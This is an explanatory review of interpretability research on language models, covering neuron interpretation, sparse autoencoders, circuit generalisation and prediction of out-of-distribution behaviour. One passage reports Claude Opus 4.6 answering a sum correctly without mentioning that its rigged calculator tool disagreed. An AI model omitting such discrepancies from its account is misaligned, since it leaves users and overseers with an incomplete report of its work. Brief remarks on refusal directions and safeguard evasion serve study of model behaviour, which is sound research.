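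Two networks trained this way could develop a private code in which the words don't mean what they seem to. The researchers tested for that by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling the order of their points. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

However, the descriptions made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as the variance score for reconstruction rose. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Such an error can survive training because naming a relevant chronicle still helps the second copy reconstruct the topic. On average, deleting false but relevant claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false and unrelated ones.

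A higher variance score didn't clearly mean a more useful autoencoder either. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 reconstructed less variance than the ones for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained information that the activity should hold. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that differences between the three models make this comparison hard to interpret.

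Descriptions cover what a layer's activity contains but not how earlier layers computed it. In one case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had computed 491 before using the tool. To check this, the researchers traced a graph, in which features for "ends in 91" outweighed those for "ends in 92".

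Descriptions in words may also leave out much of what a network does. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different technique to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. They describe these concepts as a privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing.

### The dispute over neurons

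Both methods train extra networks because most researchers had given up on interpreting neurons directly. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons must spread each concept over many of them. Cammarata recounts that a 2023 OpenAI project could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

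Cammarata now thinks that the field misread the evidence, and that most neurons that look like arbitrary mixtures started with one job and expanded from it. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase in which those letters never appear together. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate cases. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of cases had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that these shares depend on how much weak activity is included and on what counts as one job.

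Three weeks later, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) added measurements on a related model. The two studies share an author, Cammarata, and both come from the interpretability company Goodfire. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9% on average. That average could reflect a slight rise on all of the text, or a loss nearly four times as high on 1% of it and no change on the rest.

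Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Predictions this accurate can still be mostly false alarms if the neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in 1% of passages, and the model is wrong 5% of the time whether or not the neuron fires. Among 10,000 passages, the model would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the predicted firings would be real.

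Work at Anthropic supports the same conclusion. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in a Llama model responds to two unrelated things, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but its effect on the output is to promote the single word "John". Some of the disagreement in the field may come from whether researchers count the concepts a neuron responds to or the concepts it adds to the output. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which describes neurons as widely responding to several distinct concepts, counts what a neuron responds to.

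Knowing what each neuron does individually is not yet enough to explain complex behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task, which is encouraging because a researcher can study that many. But if 3% of neurons are unexplained and scattered at random, a set of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). Whether that matters depends on how the unexplained neuron interacts with the others, which can't be determined from a list of what each neuron does alone. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. In their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons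 detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the two Goodfire pieces, also objects to the texts used in these studies. It argues that a theory proves itself by predicting what happens in unfamiliar situations, and calls for results on gibberish, on attempts to get round a model's safeguards, and on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. It also proposes that an explanation should allow better predictions of the model's behaviour than reading the prompt does. The 95% accuracy does not meet that standard, since it concerns when a neuron fires and not what the model goes on to do.

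Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-standing aim of understanding models fully by splitting them into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team now gives priority to work that can help with safety within about 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

### Why the percentages do not combine

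Each of these figures measures a different stage of the work. Variance reconstructed and loss recovered measure how well researchers have split the activity into parts, whether or not they can interpret the parts. The share of neurons with one job measures how good the descriptions of those parts are. Interchange intervention accuracy comes from testing a description by experiment, one variable at a time. Multiplying these figures wouldn't give an overall level of understanding, because they are shares of different wholes and researchers measured them on different models and texts.

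The researchers who produce these figures are also wary of them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote that it is "difficult to distill this question to one number". Cammarata removed the 90% estimate from the essay and restored it only because early readers felt lost without a figure. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose judging claims about mechanisms on five separate dimensions.

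A better measure would weight each part of the network by its effect on the output, so that an account would score lower for omitting the carry than for omitting a minor detail. But that effect depends on the inputs. The account of the small adding network explains 55% of the answers to random sums, all of the answers if the units digits never produce a carry, and none if they always do. Any percentage of this kind therefore applies only to a particular set of inputs.

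## Does an account checked on one kind of input hold on another?

An account of a network can correctly predict what the network will do on new inputs only if the account stays accurate on those inputs. This is separate from whether the network keeps giving the right answers. The account that Kruthoff's networks add by carrying described them well on three-digit sums but would have wrongly predicted success on six-digit ones. An account can also wrongly predict failure. If an adding machine contains both a lookup table and a carrying routine, an account that mentions only the table predicts failure on four-digit sums that the machine adds correctly.

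### Simplified copies of a network

Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, for example by keeping only the few directions in which its internal activity varies most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2024), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues built working copies of small transformers from such simplifications and compared them with the originals on familiar and new inputs.

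The main task was matching brackets. The training strings contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the networks had to supply the right closing bracket at least ten positions after the opening one. After training on 200,000 strings, the networks made no mistakes on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. They were nearly perfect on new patterns, and about 75% correct on strings nested more deeply than any in training.

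The networks had two layers. The first appeared to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second to look up the most recent unmatched opening bracket at the same depth. In the second layer, each position has a "query" and each candidate position a "key", both lists of 32 numbers, and the layer reads mostly from the positions whose keys best match the query. To simplify this lookup, Friedman and colleagues either cut the keys and queries down to their main directions of variation or replaced each one with the nearest of a few typical values. In another version, they kept the keys and queries unchanged but made the layer read only from the single best match.

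A copy of the network with four dimensions instead of 32 made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, which the original handled almost perfectly, the copy's predictions differed considerably. A copy that used typical values showed a similar gap. On some deeper strings, at depths 11 and 12, a copy with eight dimensions did poorly where the original was right. Judging the network by these copies would therefore have underestimated how well it handles unfamiliar input.

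The copy that read only from the best match had the opposite error. It was faithful to the network on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better than the network. At those depths the network often gave the most weight to the right bracket but also gave some to others, and the simplification removed that extra weight.

The gaps also appeared in larger, four-layer models that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time. The worst case was a head that helps to copy words from earlier in the code. They cut its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16 and counted only repeated words that the original model predicted correctly. The simplified model agreed with the original 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on the other languages.

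There was no gap for Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because human-written code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. Still, the results show that an account can match a model almost perfectly on familiar inputs and clearly disagree with it on new ones. They don't show how large the gap would be for a full account of a modern language model, because all of these models were small and the team simplified only one component at a time.

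### How two descriptions come apart

The copies with fewer dimensions kept track of whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but blurred the exact depth. A simpler case shows how such a loss can go unnoticed. Consider two possible descriptions of how a network chooses the bracket to close:

- **Exact rule:** close the most recent opening bracket at the current depth.
- **Odd–even rule:** close the most recent opening bracket at any odd depth if the current depth is odd, or at any even depth if it is even.

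After `( [ ]`, the current depth is 1, and both rules give the round bracket because the square one was at depth 2. In strings nested at most two deep, all brackets at odd depths are at depth 1 and all those at even depths are at depth 2, so the rules always give the same result. After `( [ { } ]`, the current depth is again 1. The exact rule gives the round bracket, but the odd–even rule gives the curly one, because it came later and its depth, 3, is also odd.

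Both descriptions would score the same on a million strings nested two deep. Swapping internal activity between those strings wouldn't distinguish them either, since it could only replace one depth of 1 or 2 with another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* calls such hypotheses an equivalence class, meaning that the available ways of interacting with the model can't tell them apart. It compares them to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. A string nested three deep would likewise distinguish the two descriptions.

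A description fitted to data can also miss directions that the network uses on other inputs. Friedman and colleagues calculated the main directions of variation from 1,000 training strings, none nested more than ten deep. A direction that the network uses mainly for greater depths would hardly vary in that sample, so the method would discard it, and they suggest that this may have happened. Including deeper strings might help, but the method could still discard a direction that matters for the answer if it accounts for little of the variation.

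### Meanings that change with the data

A similar problem affects descriptions of single neurons. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron and looked for what they had in common. Sentences from a question-and-answer site suggested that neuron 221 in BERT's last layer responded to questions about the meaning of songs. Sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages suggested that it responded to historical events, or to sentences that open with a date. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

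The team repeated the exercise with random directions in BERT's activity, which it had no reason to think were meaningful. Two annotators both found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, compared with 80% for neurons and 14% for sets of sentences picked at random. A clear pattern among a neuron's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the neuron detects that pattern.

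Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, and each collection occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours that share a topic, and these neighbours differ between collections. Some meanings did hold across collections. A word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activity for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs within any one collection, but for only 1.9% across all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

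Looking at a neuron's effect on the output may avoid part of this problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next word, using examples from a mixed collection of text. It argues that such neurons are more likely to behave consistently, but notes that researchers could still misinterpret a neuron if its strongest responses all came from one kind of text.

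Sparse autoencoders, which researchers introduced partly to get round the difficulty of reading neurons, also depend on their training data. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, trained two of them on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had 32,768 features and saw 400 million tokens. One learned from general web text and the other from conversations with chatbots. On conversations, the standard scores were not far apart:

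| Autoencoder's training data | Variance reconstructed | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 81.2% | 96.2% |
| Web text | 75.4% | 95.1% |

The team then checked how well each autoencoder captured a "refusal direction" that earlier research had found in the model. This direction is the average difference between the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests. A single feature from the conversation autoencoder matched it better than 32 features from the web-text autoencoder combined. That feature fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. One of the web-text autoencoder's three most important features for the same direction responded to line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

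Kissane and colleagues suggest that the web-text autoencoder has no feature for harmful requests because its number of features is limited and such requests are rare in web text. Someone who used only that autoencoder might have wrongly concluded that the model had no compact mechanism for refusing. The study covered one small model with one autoencoder per dataset, so the size of the effect elsewhere is unknown.

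### Circuits that transfer and circuits that don't

Circuits vary in how well they carry over, even between inputs that a person would call the same task. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes two prompts from a grammar task in Pythia-160M, a small language model. On the first prompt, the full model favoured one verb form by 0.12 in probability, but the circuit found on the second prompt favoured the opposite form by 0.22. On the second prompt, the circuit found on the first kept most of the preference, at 0.26 compared with 0.34 for the second prompt's own circuit.

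*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested transfer between variants of several tasks in three larger models. In the task about Mary, John and the drink, circuits found on prompts with names failed on prompts that used letters instead, and vice versa, in all three models. In arithmetic and sequence completion, no pair of variants failed in both directions.

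The circuits that failed to transfer still had a lot in common. Their overlap, meaning the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either, ranged from 0.30 to 0.48. Circuits from two halves of the same variant overlapped by 0.58, and random sets of connections by 0.026. A circuit may therefore fail on new inputs even if it resembles the circuit found on those inputs.

Some circuits have a similar effect when problems are reworded. *RESCUE* (2026) located circuits behind recurring reasoning errors in two models with eight billion weights, then ablated the same circuits on rephrased problems. Accuracy rose in all ten combinations of model and error type, by an average of 15.0 percentage points for Qwen3 and 46.2 for Llama 3.1. This is good evidence that the circuits weren't specific to the original wording. But the rephrased problems kept the same reasoning structure,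 so the test doesn't show what would happen with a different structure.

### A guarantee for the circuit

One response is to build circuits only from components that don't depend on the exact choice of examples. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) start with a set of examples of one concept, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles, and any existing method for finding circuits. They delete each photograph with probability *p*, run the method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times with new random deletions. The certified circuit includes only the components that appear in more than a share *τ* of the runs, with an allowance for sampling error.

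Now suppose that somebody adds, removes or replaces *r* photographs. The chance that a run deletes every affected photograph is *p^r*, and such a run gives the same result before and after the edits. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the runs by at most 1 − *p^r*. A component that started above *τ* keeps its majority if

τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ ½, so r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

For images, Anani and colleagues used *p* = 0.6 and *τ* = 0.95. One edit could reduce a component's share from 95% to 55%, but two could reduce it to 31%, so the guarantee covers a change to only one photograph in 50. On language tasks with 100 prompts, they deleted 95–99% of the prompts in each run, and the guarantee covers between 8 and 59 edits. All these guarantees hold with 99.9% confidence.

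According to the theorem, a component's certified status stays the same after the edits, but the proof shows only that the component keeps its majority. A component that fell to 55% would still have a majority but would miss the 95% threshold, so a new certified circuit built from the edited photographs could omit it.

The method also can't detect a misleading cue shared by all the examples. If every crocodile photograph showed water, a component that detects water could appear in every run. Deletion exposes cues found in only some examples. For the class "digital watch", for example, the procedure left out neurons that responded to hands and wrists.

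The certified circuits did well on new kinds of image, although the guarantee doesn't cover them. Anani and colleagues report accuracy up to 56% higher than that of ordinary circuits on such images. This is a relative gain, from 60% to 94%, on photographs that other researchers chose because they fool image classifiers. The gain depends on the method and the model. With two other ways of scoring neurons, it was 20% and 84% on the same photographs, and in a vision transformer the certified circuits gained at most about two percentage points on any test.

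The full model got only 7% of those photographs right. The team tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that is right on 94% of images where the model is right on 7% must also disagree with the model on at least 87% of them. The circuit may well have isolated the parts that recognise crocodiles, but it is a poor account of what the model does with these photographs, presumably because it omits parts that cause the errors. A stable circuit therefore doesn't show that the model is reliable, and an accurate one can make the model seem more reliable than it is.

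### Rules for generalising an interpretation

Several researchers want the field to agree on what conclusions each kind of evidence supports. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proposed principles for this, drawing on similar mistakes in neuroscience. They ask researchers to treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis that could be wrong. Researchers should then show that the network uses the information they found there, work out what each component does with it, and establish how the components depend on one another. At every stage, they should ask how much the result depends on how it was measured.

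The principle most relevant to new inputs is to look for what stays the same across conditions. An account may hold at one level of detail but fail at another. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's general algorithm can stay fairly consistent during training and across model sizes while the components that carry it out change. For the bracket network, "it matches brackets by depth" might hold for longer strings even if "it stores depth in these four directions" does not. Hu and colleagues warn that interpretations "may be overgeneralized beyond the evidence supporting them", but they give no rule for how many conditions to test or how different they should be.

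*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* is more explicit about what follows from each kind of evidence. Its running example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in a layer predicts refusal | Refusal can be read from that layer | Whether the layer produces the refusal |
| Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works against new ways of evading safeguards |
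| A particular change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | A claim about that one run | Other prompts, unless researchers also have a model of how the parts interact |

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, the same team found that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. One common pattern was generalising from a single kind of input. The team blames unsettled terminology more than unreliable results, since readers can take a word such as "encodes" as a causal claim that the author didn't intend.

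The choice of model also limits a finding. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, note that most circuit studies examine a single model, often at a single point in training. They want researchers to state which kinds of variation their explanation is meant to cover, then test whether it does. Lee and colleagues ask that an interpretation hold on out-of-distribution inputs before anyone uses it to evaluate a model.

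None of these proposals yet lets a researcher calculate which other kinds of input an account will hold on. The theory of causal inference includes conditions under which an effect measured in one population will also hold in another. Applying them requires knowing which parts of the process differ between the two populations, and for a neural network that is often what the researcher is trying to find out. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* lists as an open question whether researchers could use such conditions to predict, before editing a model, which prompts the edit will work on.

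## Have incomplete accounts predicted behaviour on new inputs better than outputs did?

Researchers can test a partial account by using it to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, then comparing those predictions with ones based on the model's outputs. Huang, Tao and colleagues did this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), predicting which of a single language model's answers were right. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained hundreds of small models and predicted which rule each would follow. The two teams reached different conclusions about which kind of internal evidence is useful.

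### Checking whether a known variable drives an answer

Huang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama 3 8B, on five tasks. Earlier research had worked out the main steps in two of them: the task about Mary, John and the drink, and one that asks whether a price lies between two bounds. Much less was known about the other three. In these, the model had to name the country a city is in, answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark), or follow an instruction to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter.

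Their main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the variable that produced correct answers on familiar prompts is also producing the answer to a new one. For the task with names, it works as follows:

1. **State the account.** The model works out the position of the name that occurs only once, then outputs the name in that position. If the prompt mentions Mary and John and then John again, the position is "first" and the answer is Mary.
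2. **Find the variable.** A search procedure, trained on pairs of prompts that the model answered correctly, looks for directions in the model's internal activity that store the position as a causal variable, as tested by swaps between prompts.
3. **Transplant the value.** The researchers run the new prompt and copy its activity in those directions into a run on a prompt that the model is known to answer correctly. Suppose this prompt mentions Ann and Bob and then Ann again, so the right answer is Bob. If the copied value is "first", the answer should change to Ann.
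4. **Repeat and average.** They do the same with several other prompts. The score is the share of runs that give the expected answer.

A high score means the stored value controls the answer regardless of the surrounding text. A low score suggests the model reached its answer to the new prompt in some other way, so its past success is a weaker reason to trust that answer.

The expected answer depends on what the position should be, which the method lets researchers infer from either the model's answer or the prompt. For the task with names, inferring the position from the prompt would amount to already knowing the right name, which would give the method an advantage over methods that use only outputs.

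Value probing, an alternative that takes less compute, trains a simple classifier to identify the variable's value from the same directions. The score for a new prompt is the classifier's confidence. A value halfway between "first" and "second" is a warning sign.

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two kinds of baseline, confidence scores and ordinary probes. Confidence scores use the probability that the model gives to the words of its answer. Ordinary probes are classifiers trained on right and wrong answers to predict errors from the model's internal activity. They use activity at places such as the end of the prompt, whether or not it affects the answer.

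The measure of success was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### The value of a partial account

On familiar prompts, the baselines did about as well as counterfactual simulation. An ordinary probe did better on prices (0.955 against 0.907) and Harry Potter (0.940 against 0.919), confidence scores did slightly better on MMLU, and simulation did better on names and cities.

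The team then changed the prompts in ten ways that left the task the same, two for each task. Simulation had the highest AUC on eight of the ten. These are the results for seven of them:

| Task | Change to the prompt | Mechanism known | Best baseline | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Another currency sign | Main steps | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Names | Chinese names | Main steps | 0.767 | 0.997 |
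| Cities | Labels in another language | Part | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Cities | Examples all from one country | Part | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU | A misleading fifth option | Part | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Longer passages | Part | 0.931 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter | Reworded request | Part | 0.739 | 0.772 |

The probe that did well on prices saw its score fall from 0.955 to 0.627 when the currency symbol changed. It had presumably learned signs of error specific to the original format.

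Simulation beat the best baseline by about 0.23 on tasks where researchers knew the main steps of the mechanism. On tasks where they knew only part of it, simulation ranged from 0.07 better than the best baseline to 0.07 worse. This is consistent with more complete accounts giving better predictions, but the tasks also differ in other ways. The model can work out names and price ranges from the prompt alone, but it has to recall facts for cities and exam questions. A better test would compare more and less complete accounts of the same task.

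For MMLU, Huang and colleagues knew roughly how the model turns its choice into an option letter, but not how it solves problems in algebra or international law. Simulation still did slightly better than confidence scores when they added a fifth option stating that the correct answer was A, though the lead of 0.04 was about as large as the variation between repeated runs. They conclude that "even partial understanding suffices to improve correctness prediction". That is true of most of these shifts, but the improvement was small on several, and confidence scores did better on the longer Harry Potter passages.

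Partial knowledge was most useful when the model became less accurate. In the task with cities, each prompt began with two worked examples. When both examples came from Vietnam, the model got 89% of its answers right, and confidence scores and simulation each had an AUC of 0.93. When both came from Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC of confidence scores fell to 0.74, but the AUC of simulation stayed at 0.93.

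Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that a user accepts only answers above a cut-off that lets through 80% of the right ones. With 28% of all answers wrong, about 19% of the accepted answers would be wrong if the user relied on confidence scores, and about 5% if the user relied on simulation. AUC measures only how well a method ranks answers, so the user would still have to choose the cut-off, and one chosen on familiar prompts may let through more errors on new ones.

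A variable can also control the answer and still predict errors poorly. Some representations in early layers passed the swapping test almost perfectly but predicted mistakes badly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these quantities correctly whether or not its final answer is right. In the adding machine, a units digit that is always correct would not help predict mistakes in the thousands digit.

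The team deliberately kept the task the same in all ten shifts, because they defined a new kind of input relative to the mechanism for the task rather than the training data, which they could not examine. The results therefore don't cover inputs that need an extra step, such as six-digit sums given to a network that learned to carry on three-digit ones. The known variables might still control the answer on such inputs, so a high score could be misleading.

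### Two rules for the same brackets

Li and colleagues studied models whose familiar answers were almost all right. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets "true" or "false", using strings that fit two different rules:

- **Equal count:** the string has as many opening as closing brackets.
- **Nesting:** the counts are equal, and at no point in the string have more brackets closed than opened.

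| String | Equal count | Nesting | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | True | True | Yes |
| `()))` | False | False | Yes |
| `())(` | True | False | No |

Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. But on 1,000 new strings like the last one in the table, some models almost always answered "true" and others mostly answered "false", which is another example of underspecification. The models differed in depth, number of attention heads, random seed, and weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training.

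Li and colleagues then looked for internal signs of the nesting rule, using only familiar strings. At the end of a string, each attention head distributes its attention over the earlier positions. The team looked for heads that separated the positions where too many brackets had closed, such as the third and fourth in `()))`, from all the others. A head qualified if it gave every position of one kind more attention than any position of the other, on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds.

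Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings, as the nesting rule requires. The head's presence was much better at confirming the rule than its absence was at ruling it out, because 32% of the models that rejected most of the new strings had no such head.

A developer could also predict the rule without looking inside the model, from its depth, width and weight decay. For models with the same settings as some already studied, the settings predicted the rule better than the heads did, with an AUC of 0.95 against 0.85. When the team held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, the settings did little better than chance on those models (0.54), while the heads still reached 0.73.

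Every model was almost perfect on familiar strings, so accuracy on them could hardly help predict behaviour on new ones. But running a model on a few strings like `())(` would show which rule it followed, without looking inside it. Internal signs are therefore most useful when nobody has thought of the inputs that would separate the rules, and here the researchers had to think of the nesting rule before they could recognise signs of it inside a model. General statistics about attention, which made no reference to nesting, predicted about as well, but to use them the researchers had to train a classifier on other models whose behaviour on the new strings they already knew.

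The team also studied 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model had to produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's auxiliary is "does".

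Here the predictive sign was a head that attended strongly to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences. The main auxiliary was always the first auxiliary in those sentences, so the head might equally have been attending to whichever auxiliary came first. The sign was also weaker. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85% of the models that followed the rule had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the rule. Using the head to predict the rule would be right for about 72% of models, compared with 67% for guessing the main-clause rule every time.

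### A shortcut that appears only on new strings

Some of the bracket models followed neither rule on the new strings. They answered "true" if the first bracket was an opening one and "false" otherwise. Of the 30 models with one layer and no weight decay, 18 did this.

These models can't have relied on the shortcut for familiar strings. Half of those strings were true, and all the true ones start with an opening bracket, but so do about half of the false ones, which the shortcut would get wrong. It would therefore be about 75% accurate, whereas the models scored at least 99%. They must have had another method that worked on familiar strings, but the shortcut determined their answers on new ones.

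Li and colleagues think the shortcut is left over from early training. Many one-layer models that ended up comparing counts appeared to judge by the first bracket earlier in training. All the one-layer models trained with weight decay ended up with the equal-count rule, perhaps because pulling the weights towards zero removed the leftover mechanism. The team inferred this history from behaviour at saved points in training and did not trace the mechanism.

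The attention test would have correctly predicted that these models would not follow the nesting rule, because none of them had a head that tracked nesting. But it would not have shown which rule they did follow, and someone who concluded that they must be comparing counts would have been wrong on the roughly 55% of new strings that began with a closing bracket.

### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

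Li and colleagues next tested whether the heads that predicted nesting helped produce it. They made every head in a model spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions, which removed the pattern but left the rest of the network intact. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average.

On new strings, the effect depended on the type of head:

- **Violation-detecting heads** always attend to the positions where too many brackets have closed. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule less closely after the ablation.
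- **Sign-matching heads** attend to those positions only if the string also ends with too many closed brackets, and otherwise attend to the rest. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule *more* closely after the ablation.

Both types of head were more common in models that followed the nesting rule, yet the sign-matching heads seemed to interfere with it. Ablating one head at a time produced the same pattern with smaller effects. The researchers suggest that these heads are either a side effect of learning to nest or a component that malfunctions on new strings.

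The reversal appears when the team sorts heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When the team instead sorts them by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only behaviour a forecaster would have seen, ablation tends to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to consistently favouring the violating positions on new ones. The signs a forecaster could use were therefore less at odds with the causal evidence than the reversal suggests.

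Across models, the correlation between ablation's effect on accuracy for familiar strings and its effect on accuracy for new strings was only 0.24. A component that seems unimportant in familiar tests may therefore matter a great deal elsewhere. One possible reason is that backup mechanisms make up for the lost attention on familiar strings but fail on new ones.

In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average. Those heads did not interfere with the rule, but they did not clearly help produce it either. Li and colleagues therefore call the reversal in the bracket models "a proof of existence" and do not present it as a general result.

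### Causes and signs

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably indicate how it will behave. The question-forming models are evidence against this as a general rule, since their attention heads carried some information about behaviour that the heads did not seem to cause. This doesn't show that features which merely correlate with behaviour predict it better than features which cause it, because Li and colleagues did not test a predictor based on a causal variable.

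The two experiments also had different aims. Huang and colleagues wanted to know which of a single model's answers to trust. They had reason to trust an answer if it depended on a variable that usually leads to correct answers, and they did not need other models for comparison. Li and colleagues wanted to know which rule a model would apply to a whole class of inputs. They could use any internal feature that tended to occur with a rule across many models, even if the feature did not affect which rule the model applied.

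That kind of evidence requires many similar models whose behaviour on the new inputs is already known. A company with one large model can't train 270 copies to find out which internal patterns go with which failures. The link between patterns and failures may also weaken when the training procedure changes, as it did when Li and colleagues tested models with unfamiliar settings. They acknowledge that their tasks were artificial, with known rules to look for, and that individual attention heads may matter less in larger models.

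Causal evidence is also limited, because a component's influence can change on new inputs, as it did in the bracket models. Huang and colleagues identified their variables on familiar prompts. Counterfactual simulation partly guards against this problem by testing a variable's value from each new prompt. But it inserts that value into familiar prompts, so it doesn't test how the rest of the network behaves on the new prompt.

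### Later tests on code and images

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) have since tested Huang and colleagues' methods on a harder task, computer code. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, they asked two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, to write programs and then judge whether each program was correct. The models judged poorly, with accuracies of 57–74% when correct and incorrect programs counted equally. The researchers tried to predict which of these verdicts were right.

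Their causal account contained a single variable, the model's internal verdict of "yes" or "no", and did not explain how the model reached it. They located the variable in six directions of internal activity, using programs in one language, and then tested the predictors on programs in another. For Qwen3-Coder, the average AUC changed as follows:

| Method | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|
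| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Value probing | 0.758 | 0.728 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 |

Value probing beat the best non-causal method for each pair of languages by a small but statistically significant average of 0.042. Random sets of six directions did much worse, so the advantage did not come simply from using fewer numbers. Value probing also did as well as simulation, which takes much more computation, so reading the variable seems to have been enough.

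The result did not hold for gpt-oss, for which neither causal method was significantly ahead. It also did not hold under a larger shift. When Campos and colleagues moved from programming puzzles to practical tasks that use software libraries, every trained predictor for Qwen3-Coder fell to between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing, and confidence reached only 0.55.

Even where the causal methods did best, they mostly detected problems on which the model's judgements were poor. When Campos and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem, all the trained methods for Qwen3-Coder had an AUC of about 0.62. A user could use these scores to decide which problems need proper testing, but they would help much less in choosing between two solutions.

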